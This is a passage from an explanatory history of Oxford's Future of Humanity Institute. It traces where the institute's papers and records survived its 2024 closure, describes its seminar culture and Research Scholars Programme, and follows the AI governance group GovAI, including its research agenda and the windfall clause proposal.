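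Other web archives may have copies. The UK Web Archive, which the British legal deposit libraries run, has collected UK websites in bulk since 2013. The Bodleian, Oxford's main library, has a smaller web archive that includes university sites. Sandberg cites neither, and the memorial site does not link to them. Even if both have the old site, they would be more useful as backups than as a replacement, because the law lets people read most legal deposit copies only inside the libraries. They are also no safer from attack. The UK Web Archive went offline when hackers disabled the British Library's systems in October 2023.

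A server at the University of Innsbruck also has a copy of FHI's homepage, with 13 January 2021 in its address. The page leads with Ord's paper *The Edges of Our Universe*, which Sandberg cites as a preprint from April 2021. Either FHI announced the paper months early or the date in the address is not the date of the copy. A historian would need to find out which before relying on the copy.

ORA, the university's research repository, is the most durable store for the papers it has, because a library runs it as a permanent service and it does not depend on anyone from FHI. However, it holds only the papers that someone has deposited. Sandberg's final report, which contains FHI's complaint about the Philosophy Faculty, is in ORA with that Faculty listed as its author's department. The report's footnotes link to ORA for the brain emulation roadmap and for a 2012 report on surviving indefinitely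 through backup copies, so at least three of the 26 technical reports are there. The two links use different forms of ORA's address, and the older one will work only for as long as the library redirects it.

Journals and book publishers hold most of FHI's formal output, which is in little danger of being lost, although some of it is behind paywalls. Authors' own websites are less secure, because authors tend to maintain them only while they are alive and interested, and few arrange for their upkeep after that. Bostrom's website has a version of his 1998 paper on how long it would take to reach superintelligence, with postscripts he added until 2008 that are missing from the journal version. Sandberg cites the long 2022 paper on digital minds by Bostrom and Carl Shulman as published on "Nick Bostrom's Webpage". Ord's website has a copy of *Unprecedented technological risks* (2014), one of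 the 13 papers on the memorial site.

FHI and its members also ran separate sites for conferences and single topics. Bostrom's site about the simulation argument, the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation, dates from October 2001, according to Timelines Wiki. An internal FHI report for 2008 to 2010 lists it among the websites members maintained. Sandberg cites Wayback Machine copies of the sites for the 2008 catastrophic risks conference and the 2012 winter conference. The closure did not directly affect these domains, but it removed the office that might have renewed them.

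The final report has more copies than anything else FHI wrote. It is in ORA and on Squarespace, and two days after the closure a forum user named Cullen also saved it on perma.cc, a service that Harvard's law library runs to keep cited links working. This was sensible and took a few minutes, but people typically respond to a closure by making several copies of the document everyone is reading that week, when obscure documents need them more.

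### Six items traced

The table shows where six pieces of FHI's work are now, according to Sandberg's footnotes and the memorial site.

| Item | Known location | Who has to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) | ORA and the memorial site | Oxford's library; the memorial site's owner |
| FHI's first progress report (April 2006) | Wayback Machine, copy of 12 May 2006 | Internet Archive |
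| Two posts on problems of unknown difficulty | Wayback Machine, copies of 7 April 2024 | Internet Archive |
| *Systemic Risk of Modelling*, a report for Amlin (2014) | None given | Perhaps the authors or Amlin |
| *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) | Website of the Centre for the Governance of AI | The centre |
| Demis Hassabis's talk at an FHI conference (January 2011) | YouTube | YouTube and the account that posted it |

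The roadmap is the safest of the six. It was an early success, it had a report number, and somebody put it in ORA, so it would survive even if both the memorial site and the Wayback Machine were lost.

The 2006 progress report is at much greater risk of being lost, since Sandberg could point to only one copy. He quotes Bostrom's remark in it that FHI pursued "an opportunistic research agenda". FHI posted the report as a PDF newsletter, and the Wayback Machine had a copy within weeks, but it is not among the papers on the memorial site. It is more useful than most of the journal articles from the same year for understanding what FHI thought it was doing in its first months.

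The two posts explain how to estimate the value of working on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, which bore directly on FHI's choice of topics. Sandberg cites them as a contribution to reasoning under uncertainty, on a par with published papers. But they were web pages without report numbers, and the memorial site has neither post. Their authors may have posted the same text elsewhere, as researchers in this field often do.

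The Amlin report is the hardest to find. Sandberg cites three works from the insurance collaboration without links. One, the white paper *Did your model tell you all models are wrong?*, is on the memorial site as technical report 2015-4, although Sandberg dates it to 2016. The 2014 report and a 2016 study by Sandberg and Feng Zhou are not there. The old publications list has two insurance papers from 2013, both described as parts of a work called *Systemic Risks of Modelling*, so they may be chapters of the 2014 report under a slightly different title. If so, a Wayback Machine copy of the list might still lead to the files. Amlin paid for the work and probably received copies, but a company has little reason to keep an old research report publicly available.

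When the governance team left Oxford, it moved the governance agenda and its other publications to its own website. It had a reason to look after them because its current work built on them. Still, Sandberg's link to another of the team's papers, on cryptography, leads to the file server of a commercial website builder, and a redesign of the site could break that link even if the paper itself was safe.

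Hassabis gave his talk when DeepMind, the AI company he had co-founded, was only a few months old. Sandberg links to the video on YouTube, but his link for the conference itself goes to the old site. He links directly to that site in only one other footnote, for the announcement of a £10 million grant for a new AI centre. These two links are the most likely in his report to be dead. The Wayback Machine may have a copy of either page, which readers can look for by entering the old address there.

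Five of the six items have a known public location, and only the roadmap has two independent ones. FHI's numbered reports survived well because their numbers made them easy to list and collect, and the governance papers survived well because an organisation that still exists wanted them. Web pages, newsletters and reports for a client had neither advantage. The importance of the items had little to do with how well they survived.

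### What was never public

Almost none of FHI's emails, drafts, raw data and meeting notes are available. These records would show how the institute reached its conclusions and which ideas it gave up.

FHI's correspondence must have been enormous. In the forum discussion of Sandberg's report, Carrick Flynn wrote that he was the administrator who had handled the 308-email grant. The letters and emails about that grant would be good evidence in the dispute over whether the Faculty was obstructive or FHI was careless. If they survive, they are presumably in university accounts or Flynn's own files. Staff also had a habit of using Gmail instead of Outlook, which greatly annoyed the Faculty. Oxford keeps control of messages in a university account when the owner leaves, but the owner of a private Gmail account decides whether to keep or delete what is in it.

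Drafts are more likely to survive if many people received them. FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to the people who attended its January 2011 conference, more than three years before the book came out. Comparing it with the published text would show how Bostrom's argument changed while a study group at FHI was discussing it. The manuscript is not on the memorial site, but dozens of people may have received it, so a copy could easily turn up in somebody's old email. A draft that only two colleagues saw in a shared Google document is much less likely to be found.

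FHI datasets published by a journal, such as David Manheim and Gregory Lewis's collection of accidents in which people were exposed to dangerous pathogens, are as safe as the articles they accompany. It is less clear whether the data from older work survive. The memorial site has the five-page technical report on the 2008 survey of catastrophic risks, but not the forms that participants filled in. One of Sandberg's photographs shows people at a workshop that year completing what were probably those forms. Without the individual answers, nobody can reanalyse the survey, which was one of the first attempts to ask experts how likely humanity was to die out.

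Some meeting notes survived until at least April 2024, because Sandberg quotes the wording of strategy discussions from 2011 and 2014. He also prints a page from the notebook in which Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who helped set up the institute, tried out names for it. Cotton-Barratt still had his resignation letter three years after he sent it. These examples suggest that a fair amount of internal material is in private hands. Finding it depends on asking the right person, which will get harder each year as fewer people are left to ask and more of them lose their old files.

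The computers, however, belonged to the university. Hammond heard a few weeks before the closure that he would have to return his, so he had some chance to copy his files. Ough does not report whether others had the same notice, or whether Oxford kept, reused or wiped the machines. A university would normally erase a computer before giving it to someone else, so files that existed only on a returned machine are probably gone unless the university had backed them up.

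Hammond and his colleagues left FHI's office in Trajan House at about the same time, and university staff then forbade the other organisations in the building to use it. Any papers the institute still had would have been in that office, where boxes from the move out of Littlegate House had stood unopened for months. FHI had not brought the big whiteboards from Littlegate House. Ough does not say who cleared the office or where its contents went.

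The University Archives, part of the Bodleian, keep the administrative records of Oxford and its departments, and a closed institute's files could go there through the Faculty. Sandberg, Ough and the closing statement do not mention such a transfer or describe the rules Oxford applied to FHI's records. These omissions are weak evidence of what happened, because none of these accounts is about archives and a university can take in a department's files without announcing it. It is not publicly established whether Oxford kept FHI's files, and only the university could settle the question.

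Oxford is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request recorded information that a public body holds. A request could establish whether the Faculty still has FHI's minutes and budgets, and perhaps reveal its reasons for the hiring freeze. The Act protects personal data, which would cover most of the investigation into Bostrom and much of the staff correspondence, and it applies only to records Oxford still has. A department may lawfully destroy routine files once it no longer needs them, so a request is more likely to succeed soon than in ten years.

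Funders are the other likely source. Open Philanthropy, Amlin and the Oxford Martin School must all have received proposals and progress reports from FHI, which would describe what the institute planned to do and what it later did. The proposals would be especially useful for work that stopped, because they would describe a project even if nobody wrote the paper.

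## Seminars, whiteboards and the training of junior researchers

Several people described FHI's way of working while the institute was open, and at least one organisation considered recreating it after the closure.

### The whiteboard room

In the early 2010s FHI moved to a larger office downstairs in Littlegate House. Sandberg insisted on more whiteboards than the old rooms had, and the new office had a central room with boards all the way round. Staff called it the "whiteboard panopticon", according to Ough, and used it to sketch ideas for AI safety, the likely course of an interstellar war, and what music would be like in a world with more than one dimension of time. Sandberg describes the boards as the "shared brains" of FHI, and says he often failed to reach his office because colleagues drew him into conversation on the way.

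Cotton-Barratt gave the clearest account of these conversations in an April 2024 online discussion, *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"*. He imagined someone arriving with a model of how aliens might build advanced AI. If the model was at all interesting, he thought, four people at FHI would spend three hours at a whiteboard working out details and variations, and one of them would offer to send round a first draft of a paper. He called the example a caricature, but it shows how people at FHI worked. They tried to model a question at once, even if none of them was an expert, and mostly put off asking what use the answer would be. They were fairly ruthless about dropping lines of thought that did not help them understand something important.

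FHI held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for presenting research or discussing ideas, often informally. At a seminar in May 2012, Bostrom, Drexler and the physicist David Deutsch discussed how to analyse the limits of technological progress. Ord, Evans and Cotton-Barratt also attended.

Seminars mattered more because Bostrom was otherwise hard to reach. He came in during the afternoon, worked into the small hours, and disliked interruptions. Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. In seminars, junior staff could watch him think. Cotton-Barratt says that Bostrom had little patience with side issues or showing off, and did not mind being a bit disagreeable to get to the heart of a question. Others learned to do the same, and knowing that their own talks would get this treatment gave them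 a reason to work on important questions.

FHI did not require its researchers to teach, and over time it put less pressure on them to publish in the usual academic forms. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Operations staff joined the discussions and helped to write papers. Members went to demography workshops and insurance conferences, and gave technical support to the pharmacology department. But Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty, so junior staff and visitors had to provide much of the variety in disciplines.

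### The Research Scholars Programme

Many people applied when FHI advertised jobs, but staff often found them too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The Research Scholars Programme was meant to produce better candidates. According to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* page, it aimed to foster the skill of choosing actions "for their all-things-considered effects". In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Cotton-Barratt (2020) similarly said he wanted people who were decent at working out what to do when there were countless possibilities, and he saw research as only one use for that ability.

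The first nine scholars, chosen from about 150 applicants, started in October 2018. Another ten followed, chosen from about 250. Just under half of them were strangers to everyone on the selection committee. For two years, they received a salary, an Oxford affiliation and nearly complete freedom. The programme's support included six-week project cycles, quarterly reviews, a personal advisory board and a major project in the second year.

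In August 2020 Rose Hadshar, the programme's manager, published comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. Most of them loved the freedom. One called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time, and another said, with some irony, that it had done more for their personal growth than for their career or their impact on the world.

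The complaints are more informative about how FHI passed on its skills. One scholar with a background in mathematics had expected to cope well with little supervision because they had written their master's thesis that way. But a supervisor had picked the theorem for that thesis, and a proof is either valid or not. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and had little to go on when deciding whether a paper was good or whether to change course. Other scholars missed having senior people in their own subject. One of the few philosophers felt academically isolated, even though the institute belonged to a philosophy faculty. Another scholar said that all the talks, seminars and sessions had hurt their productivity, especially in the first year.

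Hadshar was recruiting for the next cohort when she published these comments, so the complaints are probably more informative than the praise. She also warned that the sample was probably not representative. Several scholars lacked guidance on which questions to pursue and when to give up on one, which FHI was supposed to be good at. This suggests that working in the same building as Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg was not enough. Cotton-Barratt described mentoring as more like "a thousand small things" than one or two big skills, and thought that most people would learn different parts of it from different mentors. He also thought that a sense of which problems matter would be hard to pick up outside the effective altruism community.

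Some scholars influenced policy before they left, advising the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its national AI strategy. Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and eight agreed to let the Future of Humanity Institute announce their plans in *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Ashwin Acharya became an analyst at a think tank on emerging technology. Carina Prunkl moved to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, and Cassidy Nelson stayed at FHI as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team.

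It is hard to know how much of this the programme caused. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues tried to find out by surveying the scholars, recording where they went next, and comparing them with people who had narrowly missed joining. He did not plan to publish the results, because in such a small group they could have exposed individuals, though he liked the idea of releasing an aggregate summary later. No summary seems to have appeared, which is a loss because the comparison would be the best available evidence on whether FHI's way of training researchers worked. Cotton-Barratt said the scholars might have done good work but less of it than they would have done elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation.

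FHI also launched doctoral scholarships in 2018 for students already working on related subjects at Oxford, and encouraged them to contribute to its research. The students came from fields including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Their degrees belonged to other departments, so the scholarships gave FHI a way around the rules that stopped it from hiring senior people in those disciplines.

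### Short contracts

FHI usually hired people for two or three years. Sandberg defends this by saying it is "basically impossible" to fire anyone at Oxford. With short contracts, FHI could take a chance on unusual people and let them go if they did not work out. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of hires were offered an extension, and says the system favoured people who loved the work over careerists.

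The 30% is a rough recollection, and it is unclear whom it covers. The research scholars had two-year posts by design, so including them would lower the figure even if FHI was satisfied with all of them. The hiring freeze may also have forced out people whom FHI wanted to keep.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Richard Chappell agreed that short contracts could be useful for trying out untested junior researchers. But he said they also deter mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never leave a permanent post for a temporary one. He objected to the idea that anyone unwilling to gamble their academic career must be a careerist. Another commenter shared his unease and added that such contracts probably cause a lot of mental health problems. This commenter suggested that if the real difficulty was that Oxford could not fire people, the lesson might be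 to set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

Chappell's objection is strong, because FHI was short of the people he describes. Its scholars wanted more senior colleagues in their own subjects, and the short contracts made such colleagues harder to attract. But the contracts also meant that people regularly left for other organisations after two or three years at FHI, which probably spread its habits more widely than a small permanent staff would have.

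### How the culture faded

The pandemic emptied the whiteboard room in early 2020, but some of the training continued online. That summer FHI ran a six-week remote fellowship for 27 people, up from 11 the year before. According to the *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, it drew about 300 applications, and the fellows ranged from undergraduates to postdocs. Each normally had a mentor at FHI or at another organisation, such as OpenAI or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Scheduled meetings with a mentor work fairly well by video, but chance conversations like those that kept Sandberg from his office are much harder to reproduce.

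The freeze did more lasting damage to the Research Scholars Programme. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records that in May 2020 the funder recommended two grants worth £1,298,023 to hire future scholars. FHI planned to take eight more people and accepted applications until mid-September, but late that year the university stopped it from taking on new scholars. Because posts lasted two years, the programme would soon empty without new scholars. Its founder, Cotton-Barratt, resigned in August 2021.

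FHI lost its whiteboard panopticon when it moved to Trajan House, but group discussions continued for a while. One of Sandberg's photographs shows FHI members in October 2021 talking about global food crises with ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on feeding people after a catastrophe. The seminars and salons were tailing off by late 2022, and Bostrom's suspension the following January removed the person who had set their tone. So most of the culture had gone at least a year before FHI closed in April 2024.

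### What the records can convey

The records of how FHI worked include Sandberg's memoir and photographs, Ough's interviews and a few filmed talks. The scholars' comments and Cotton-Barratt's answers are particularly useful because they date from 2020, when FHI was still open.

Someone could use these records to copy FHI's timetable, room layout and terms of employment, but hardly its judgement. A newcomer would learn more from an ordinary seminar in which Bostrom told a speaker that the point did not matter than from a filmed lecture, which presents an argument the speaker has already worked out. No recording of such a seminar seems to be public.

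Some of the gaps in the written record were deliberate. Cotton-Barratt said in 2020 that he had started the Research Scholars Programme with a mostly implicit theory of how it would do good. He discussed parts of it with the scholars but was wary of writing it down, because a written version can easily be "dumber than your real internal sense of it". He guessed that Bostrom felt the same way about FHI, perhaps more strongly. This was reasonable while people could ask them in person, but it left much less on paper for anyone who came later.

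Some of the judgement can be put into words, however. Cotton-Barratt's talk *Prospecting for Gold* explains how to look for the most valuable ways to do good. He counted it among his most useful work, even though it was more about spreading ideas than finding new ones. Quite a few people had told him they got something out of it or a similar piece.

### The "FHI of the West"

Within days of the closure, Habryka made the most explicit attempt to replace FHI. He runs LessWrong through the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, which also has a conference and research campus in Berkeley, California. In *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"*, he asked researchers, founders and funders whether they would join or support a "spiritual successor". The name "FHI of the West" was a joke about American colleges that call themselves the Harvard of the West.

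Habryka argued that others had taken up FHI's ideas but not its way of working. He knew of no other place where people could think about humanity's future in an open-ended way, with operational support and close contact with each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group in Berkeley, had moved from research to advocacy. The nearest remaining equivalent was a team inside Open Philanthropy, and he doubted that a grantmaker was the right place for such work. He was fairly confident that he could raise the money and handle the logistics, but less sure that enough excellent researchers would come. He admitted that nobody at Lightcone was as skilled a researcher as Bostrom.

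Cotton-Barratt liked the aim but doubted the method. He wrote that FHI had been one of the few places in the world where people could seriously discuss these subjects, but that this was no longer true, so a copy would fill a gap that had partly closed. He advised Habryka to start by finding research leads who could do as Bostrom had done: keep seminars focused on important questions, turn away people who would add only a little, and have enough good ideas of their own to attract others. He guessed that 10 to 30 people in the world might be suitable. He also suggested starting with gatherings of a week or two, then offering visits of one to three months, and founding a permanent group only if those went well.

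One supporter replied that Bell Labs and the Royal Society had mostly not been led by star researchers, and that Habryka would be an excellent choice. Cotton-Barratt agreed that Habryka would be good at running the place but thought the research lead was a different job. Another commenter objected to the name because Lightcone's intellectual tastes came from Berkeley and had often conflicted with FHI's. Habryka agreed and said he would drop the name before any launch.

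A deeper disagreement concerned speed. Habryka wanted his institute to publish blog posts and comments, and perhaps hold live panels on events as they happened, because AI was changing too fast for books and months of academic review. He said Bostrom had seemed to agree. But Cotton-Barratt thought much of FHI's value came from people who explored a question for hours without asking where it was leading. *Superintelligence* began in 2009 as one chapter of another book and took five years to appear. An institute that has to respond to each week's news would find it hard to let a chapter grow like that. Habryka recognised the danger of focusing too much on news, but he did not explain how his institute would leave room for slow work.

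The proposal did not lead to a new institute. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for donations that November, Habryka (2024) wrote that he had considered creating one "in one big push" but had decided against it for now. He hoped instead to grow it slowly from the people who came to Lightcone's events and fellowships, which was close to Cotton-Barratt's advice. The campus then supported six people long-term.

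A lawsuit and a shortage of money were part of the reason. The bankruptcy estate of FTX, Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, had sued Lightcone over grants it had received, and Habryka said the lawsuit had made Lightcone a particularly bad home for a new institute. Open Philanthropy could no longer support Lightcone, and the nonprofit needed to raise $3 million to survive the next twelve months. Habryka still hoped to return to the project, but in late 2025 Lightcone's leading plans for 2026 were tools based on language models, better ways to distribute donations, and public communication about the risks of AI. They did not include an FHI of the West, and the proposal seems to have lapsed.

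### Copying the structure or carrying the culture

In the final report, Sandberg quotes an anonymous FHI member who wrote that the institute had depended on rare people and a particular culture, and that an administrator who reproduced its structure without them would be "like the cargo cult". The comparison is with Pacific islanders who are said to have built imitation airstrips after the Second World War in the hope that the supply planes would return.

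FHI's short contracts illustrate the danger. Sandberg thought they made sense because Oxford could not fire people. When Habryka quoted Sandberg's list of what had made FHI work, he kept the contracts and the 30% figure but cut this explanation. He did not say he would adopt such contracts, but a reader who took the list as a recipe could easily copy them at an organization that could fire people.

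The same member also thought that the culture had already spread through the rationalist and effective altruist networks. This fits with the warning about cargo cults, since both imply that FHI's habits spread through people rather than through an organisation's formal structure. But the evidence that the culture had already spread through these networks is mixed.

FHI's subjects have spread to other institutes. Häggström, who visited FHI in 2012 and 2016 and found it a "uniquely powerful and creative research environment", lists several that it helped to inspire. They include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose first executive director was Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Mimir Center in Stockholm, which Sandberg has since joined. Forethought and Bostrom's new Macrostrategy Research Initiative also work on some of FHI's questions. However, an institute can take up a subject or hire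 a former member without working in the same way, so these links don't show that people elsewhere hold seminars like FHI's or have the same freedom to follow an idea. The Research Scholars Programme appears to have ended without another organisation taking it over.

The best evidence on the habits themselves is an exchange about Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Cotton-Barratt guessed that people there would spend fifteen minutes over lunch discussing the model of aliens building AI, then go back to work. Someone who worked at Constellation replied that this was mainly because most people there had jobs to do, whereas FHI had paid its researchers to study whatever they liked, and added that Constellation might now be the best place in the world to get good answers to the question about aliens. Cotton-Barratt accepted that jobs mattered, but recalled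 that even people at FHI with other main jobs often spent time on the big open questions.

Both of them may be right, and either explanation is evidence that the culture had not fully spread. Many people could have the skills for FHI's kind of conversation but seldom have one, because their employers want something else from them. Cotton-Barratt wondered whether Constellation could make some of its common rooms more like FHI, but thought this would be hard unless those rooms had a strong identity.

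## The AI governance group

The AI governance group left Oxford as a unit almost three years before FHI closed. The EA Forum's reference page *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the group's independence to June 2021. The group kept its name and most of its people, and it now has about as many staff as FHI had at its peak.

The group's history began at Yale in 2016, with a research group on the global politics of AI. Dafoe set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI the next year, and in 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, now runs GovAI, and in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) he counts ten years from the Yale group's start.

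### Two explanations for leaving

Sandberg writes that the group left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administrators. GovAI gave a different reason when it announced the move. It said Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, but Oxford had told the group that he could not hold both posts and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he did.

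The two accounts are compatible. In the same announcement, GovAI said that it had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly for the "much lower administrative overhead", and that most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Dafoe's new job probably determined the timing of a move that the group had other reasons to make. FHI staff still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation, which gave GovAI a reason to be polite that Sandberg did not have when he wrote his account as the Faculty closed his institute.

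### What moved

The first announcement named five people from FHI who were likely to be prominent in the new organisation, and all five soon had roles in it. When GovAI relaunched that autumn, Garfinkel was acting director, Alexis Carlier was head of strategy and Anne le Roux was operations manager. Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow, and Ord sat on the advisory board. GovAI also listed 18 affiliates who worked elsewhere. Three of them, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Baobao Zhang, appear in Sandberg's photograph of the 2017 launch.

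GovAI separated from FHI gradually. While Garfinkel ran GovAI, he was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. The two organisations also shared a building. GovAI's UK office stayed in Oxford until April 2025, when it moved to King's Cross in London.

Leaving Oxford freed GovAI from the Faculty's rules, but the new organisation had no legal status of its own. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity, became its temporary fiscal sponsor and handled its money and administration. By 2024 its sponsor was Effective Ventures, and GovAI had to spin out a second time. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its operations team more than doubled that year, partly to take over work that Effective Ventures had done.

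Some of the same donors as before funded GovAI. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had added more than $600,000. GovAI's spending then rose to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to what Open Philanthropy firmly committed in 2018 to fund all of FHI for three years. GovAI could use its money to hire, and its full-time staff doubled from about 20 to 40 in two years. But it still relied on a few donors, and in early 2025 it planned to hire a fundraiser to find others.

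GovAI had its own name and web domain at FHI, so it could keep both when it left. The addresses printed in some of its Oxford papers still point to FHI's old site, though. Some later work is credited to both FHI and GovAI. For example, Ord's 2022 paper on the development of the atomic bomb is on the FHI memorial site's list of key FHI papers, but GovAI published it after the split.

The fellowships for junior researchers also continued and grew. Applications for the three-month programme rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI's latest annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 81 in one place and 74 in another. GovAI also has research scholars, who get a year of freedom and support. These posts resemble FHI's Research Scholars Programme in name and idea, but they last half as long and cover only AI governance.

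About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. GovAI gives no comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place, so it is hard to know how many would have entered the field anyway. Cotton-Barratt had planned to make that comparison for FHI's scholars.

### What it gave up

The most obvious loss was the Oxford affiliation, which FHI's own staff had been reluctant to give up. The application figures show no sign that losing it hurt GovAI's recruitment, but public interest in AI grew so quickly in these years that it could have hidden any effect.

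GovAI also lost most of its founder's time. Dafoe stayed on as president while leading a strategy and governance team at DeepMind, then left the board in 2024, when it changed from advisory to formal. At least three of the five board members at the end of 2025 had earlier ties to FHI: Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jeffrey Ding.

Dafoe's two roles caused an argument as soon as GovAI announced them. One commenter saw a severe conflict of interest, because DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and GovAI studied how states might regulate AI companies. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but stood by the main objection. GovAI replied that people would stay out of decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and that no single sector would have a majority on its board. It also said it was not then accepting money from private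 companies.

These rules were sensible but could not remove the problem entirely. A recusal rule covers a particular decision, such as whether to publish a ranking of AI companies, but does much less to prevent gradual influence on which questions a group thinks are worth asking.

### From the 2018 agenda to the work of 2025 and 2026

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out the questions that the group hoped to answer. He distinguished the field from AI safety, which deals with how to build AI, and defined it as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. He named four sources of catastrophe:

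- totalitarian governments that AI makes almost impossible to remove
- war between great powers
- superhuman AI whose goals conflict with human values
- competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value in order to keep up

Dafoe divided the research into three parts and compared them to parts of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do and how soon, which is like a builder's knowledge of the strength and price of steel. "AI politics" covers the conflicting interests of governments, companies and the public, which are like those of a city's developers and residents. "Ideal governance" covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate, which are like the city's master plan.

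The table compares some of the agenda's questions with GovAI's recent publications and plans.

| Question in 2018 | GovAI's work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| How will AI affect jobs and inequality? | Continues, with estimates of how much of each company's work AI could affect |
| How fast will AI progress, and could it speed up its own development? | Continues, with forecasts to 2028 and work on an "intelligence explosion" |
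| How could outsiders check that developers meet safety standards? | Continues, with proposals for independent reviews of companies' safety policies |
| Could AI cause a war between great powers? | No title on this in 2025; work on military uses planned for 2026 |
| Could AI make totalitarian rule permanent? | No title on this in 2025 |
| What values should guide AI, and what would a good future look like? | Mostly gone, except for work on sharing AI's benefits |

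Much of GovAI's newer work concerns things that did not exist in 2018. Its researchers study AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and propose ways to trace an agent's actions to its user. They advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out when a system would be too dangerous and what the company would do about it. They also work on the details of laws such as the EU's AI Act. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

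The style of the research has also changed. Dafoe's agenda is mostly a long list of questions, and he told readers to start with the ones that most interested them. A typical GovAI report is now meant to give decision-makers a number. In December 2025, for example, Luca Righetti considered a scenario in which AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, or 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Outside reviewers gave similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

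This shift towards practical advice began while the group was still at Oxford, before it became an independent nonprofit that had to show its funders results. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Dafoe had already added a fourth part to the agenda, on turning long-term goals into near-term policy. In the 2021 discussion, GovAI said that most of its work had been "fairly foundational" but that it had given more concrete advice over the previous year or two. Governments and companies had started to ask for that advice, and the group's members wanted to give it.

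GovAI credits the 2018 agenda with helping to define the field, and Sandberg largely agrees. Both have an interest in saying so, but the agenda could have shaped the field even if its publisher later neglected half of it. The spin-out still preserved the organisation better than it preserved the agenda. GovAI seems to have done the least with the questions closest to FHI's other work, which were about permanent tyranny and the kind of future people should want.

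### The windfall clause

One of the group's best-known proposals was for AI companies to promise in advance that, if AI made a few of them extraordinarily rich, those companies would donate a large share of the profits. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for example by supporting people who had lost their jobs to AI. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) made the proposal in *The Windfall Clause*, and a longer report of the same name by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) followed.

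The clause works like an income tax with rising bands, except that the bands are set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion for the year.

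The promise would have been fairly cheap to make in 2019, because such profits were unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of them and put the expected cost at $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor had given in cash in 2015. (Discounting at the 10% a year they mention gives roughly $1 billion, so they presumably used a slightly higher rate.) Their legal argument also relied on the low expected cost. American courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time, so the promise should be lawful even if it later proves very expensive. By the same reasoning, the promise becomes more expensive and harder to justify to shareholders as huge profits become more likely, so the best time to sign was probably when the proposal came out.

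O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They argued for the clause because it needed the agreement of only a few companies, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and because it could send money across borders. They also worried that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying, which careful drafting could only partly prevent.

Outsiders soon took up the idea. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added it to a mathematical model of companies racing to deploy powerful AI before it is safe. In the model, companies gained from joining in a wide range of scenarios, joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis, warned that a competition authority might declare the clause void if the whole industry joined. Its author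 thought this unlikely but serious enough to guard against.

No AI company seems to have signed a windfall clause. The nearest thing may be the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, which Nolan (2025) reported when OpenAI restructured. The foundation plans to spend the money on health research and on helping society cope with disruption from AI, which could include widespread job losses. These aims overlap with the clause's, but the pledge is for a fixed sum, while payments under the clause would rise with profits.

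The idea now has its own organisation, the Windfall Trust, which began as a project of the Future of Life Institute. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a trust that would hold the donated money on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. Anna Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, has since argued for a global dividend system in *The Missing Institution*. The trust's work is now much broader than a promise by companies, and includes an atlas of policies for economic disruption from AI, which it introduced in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

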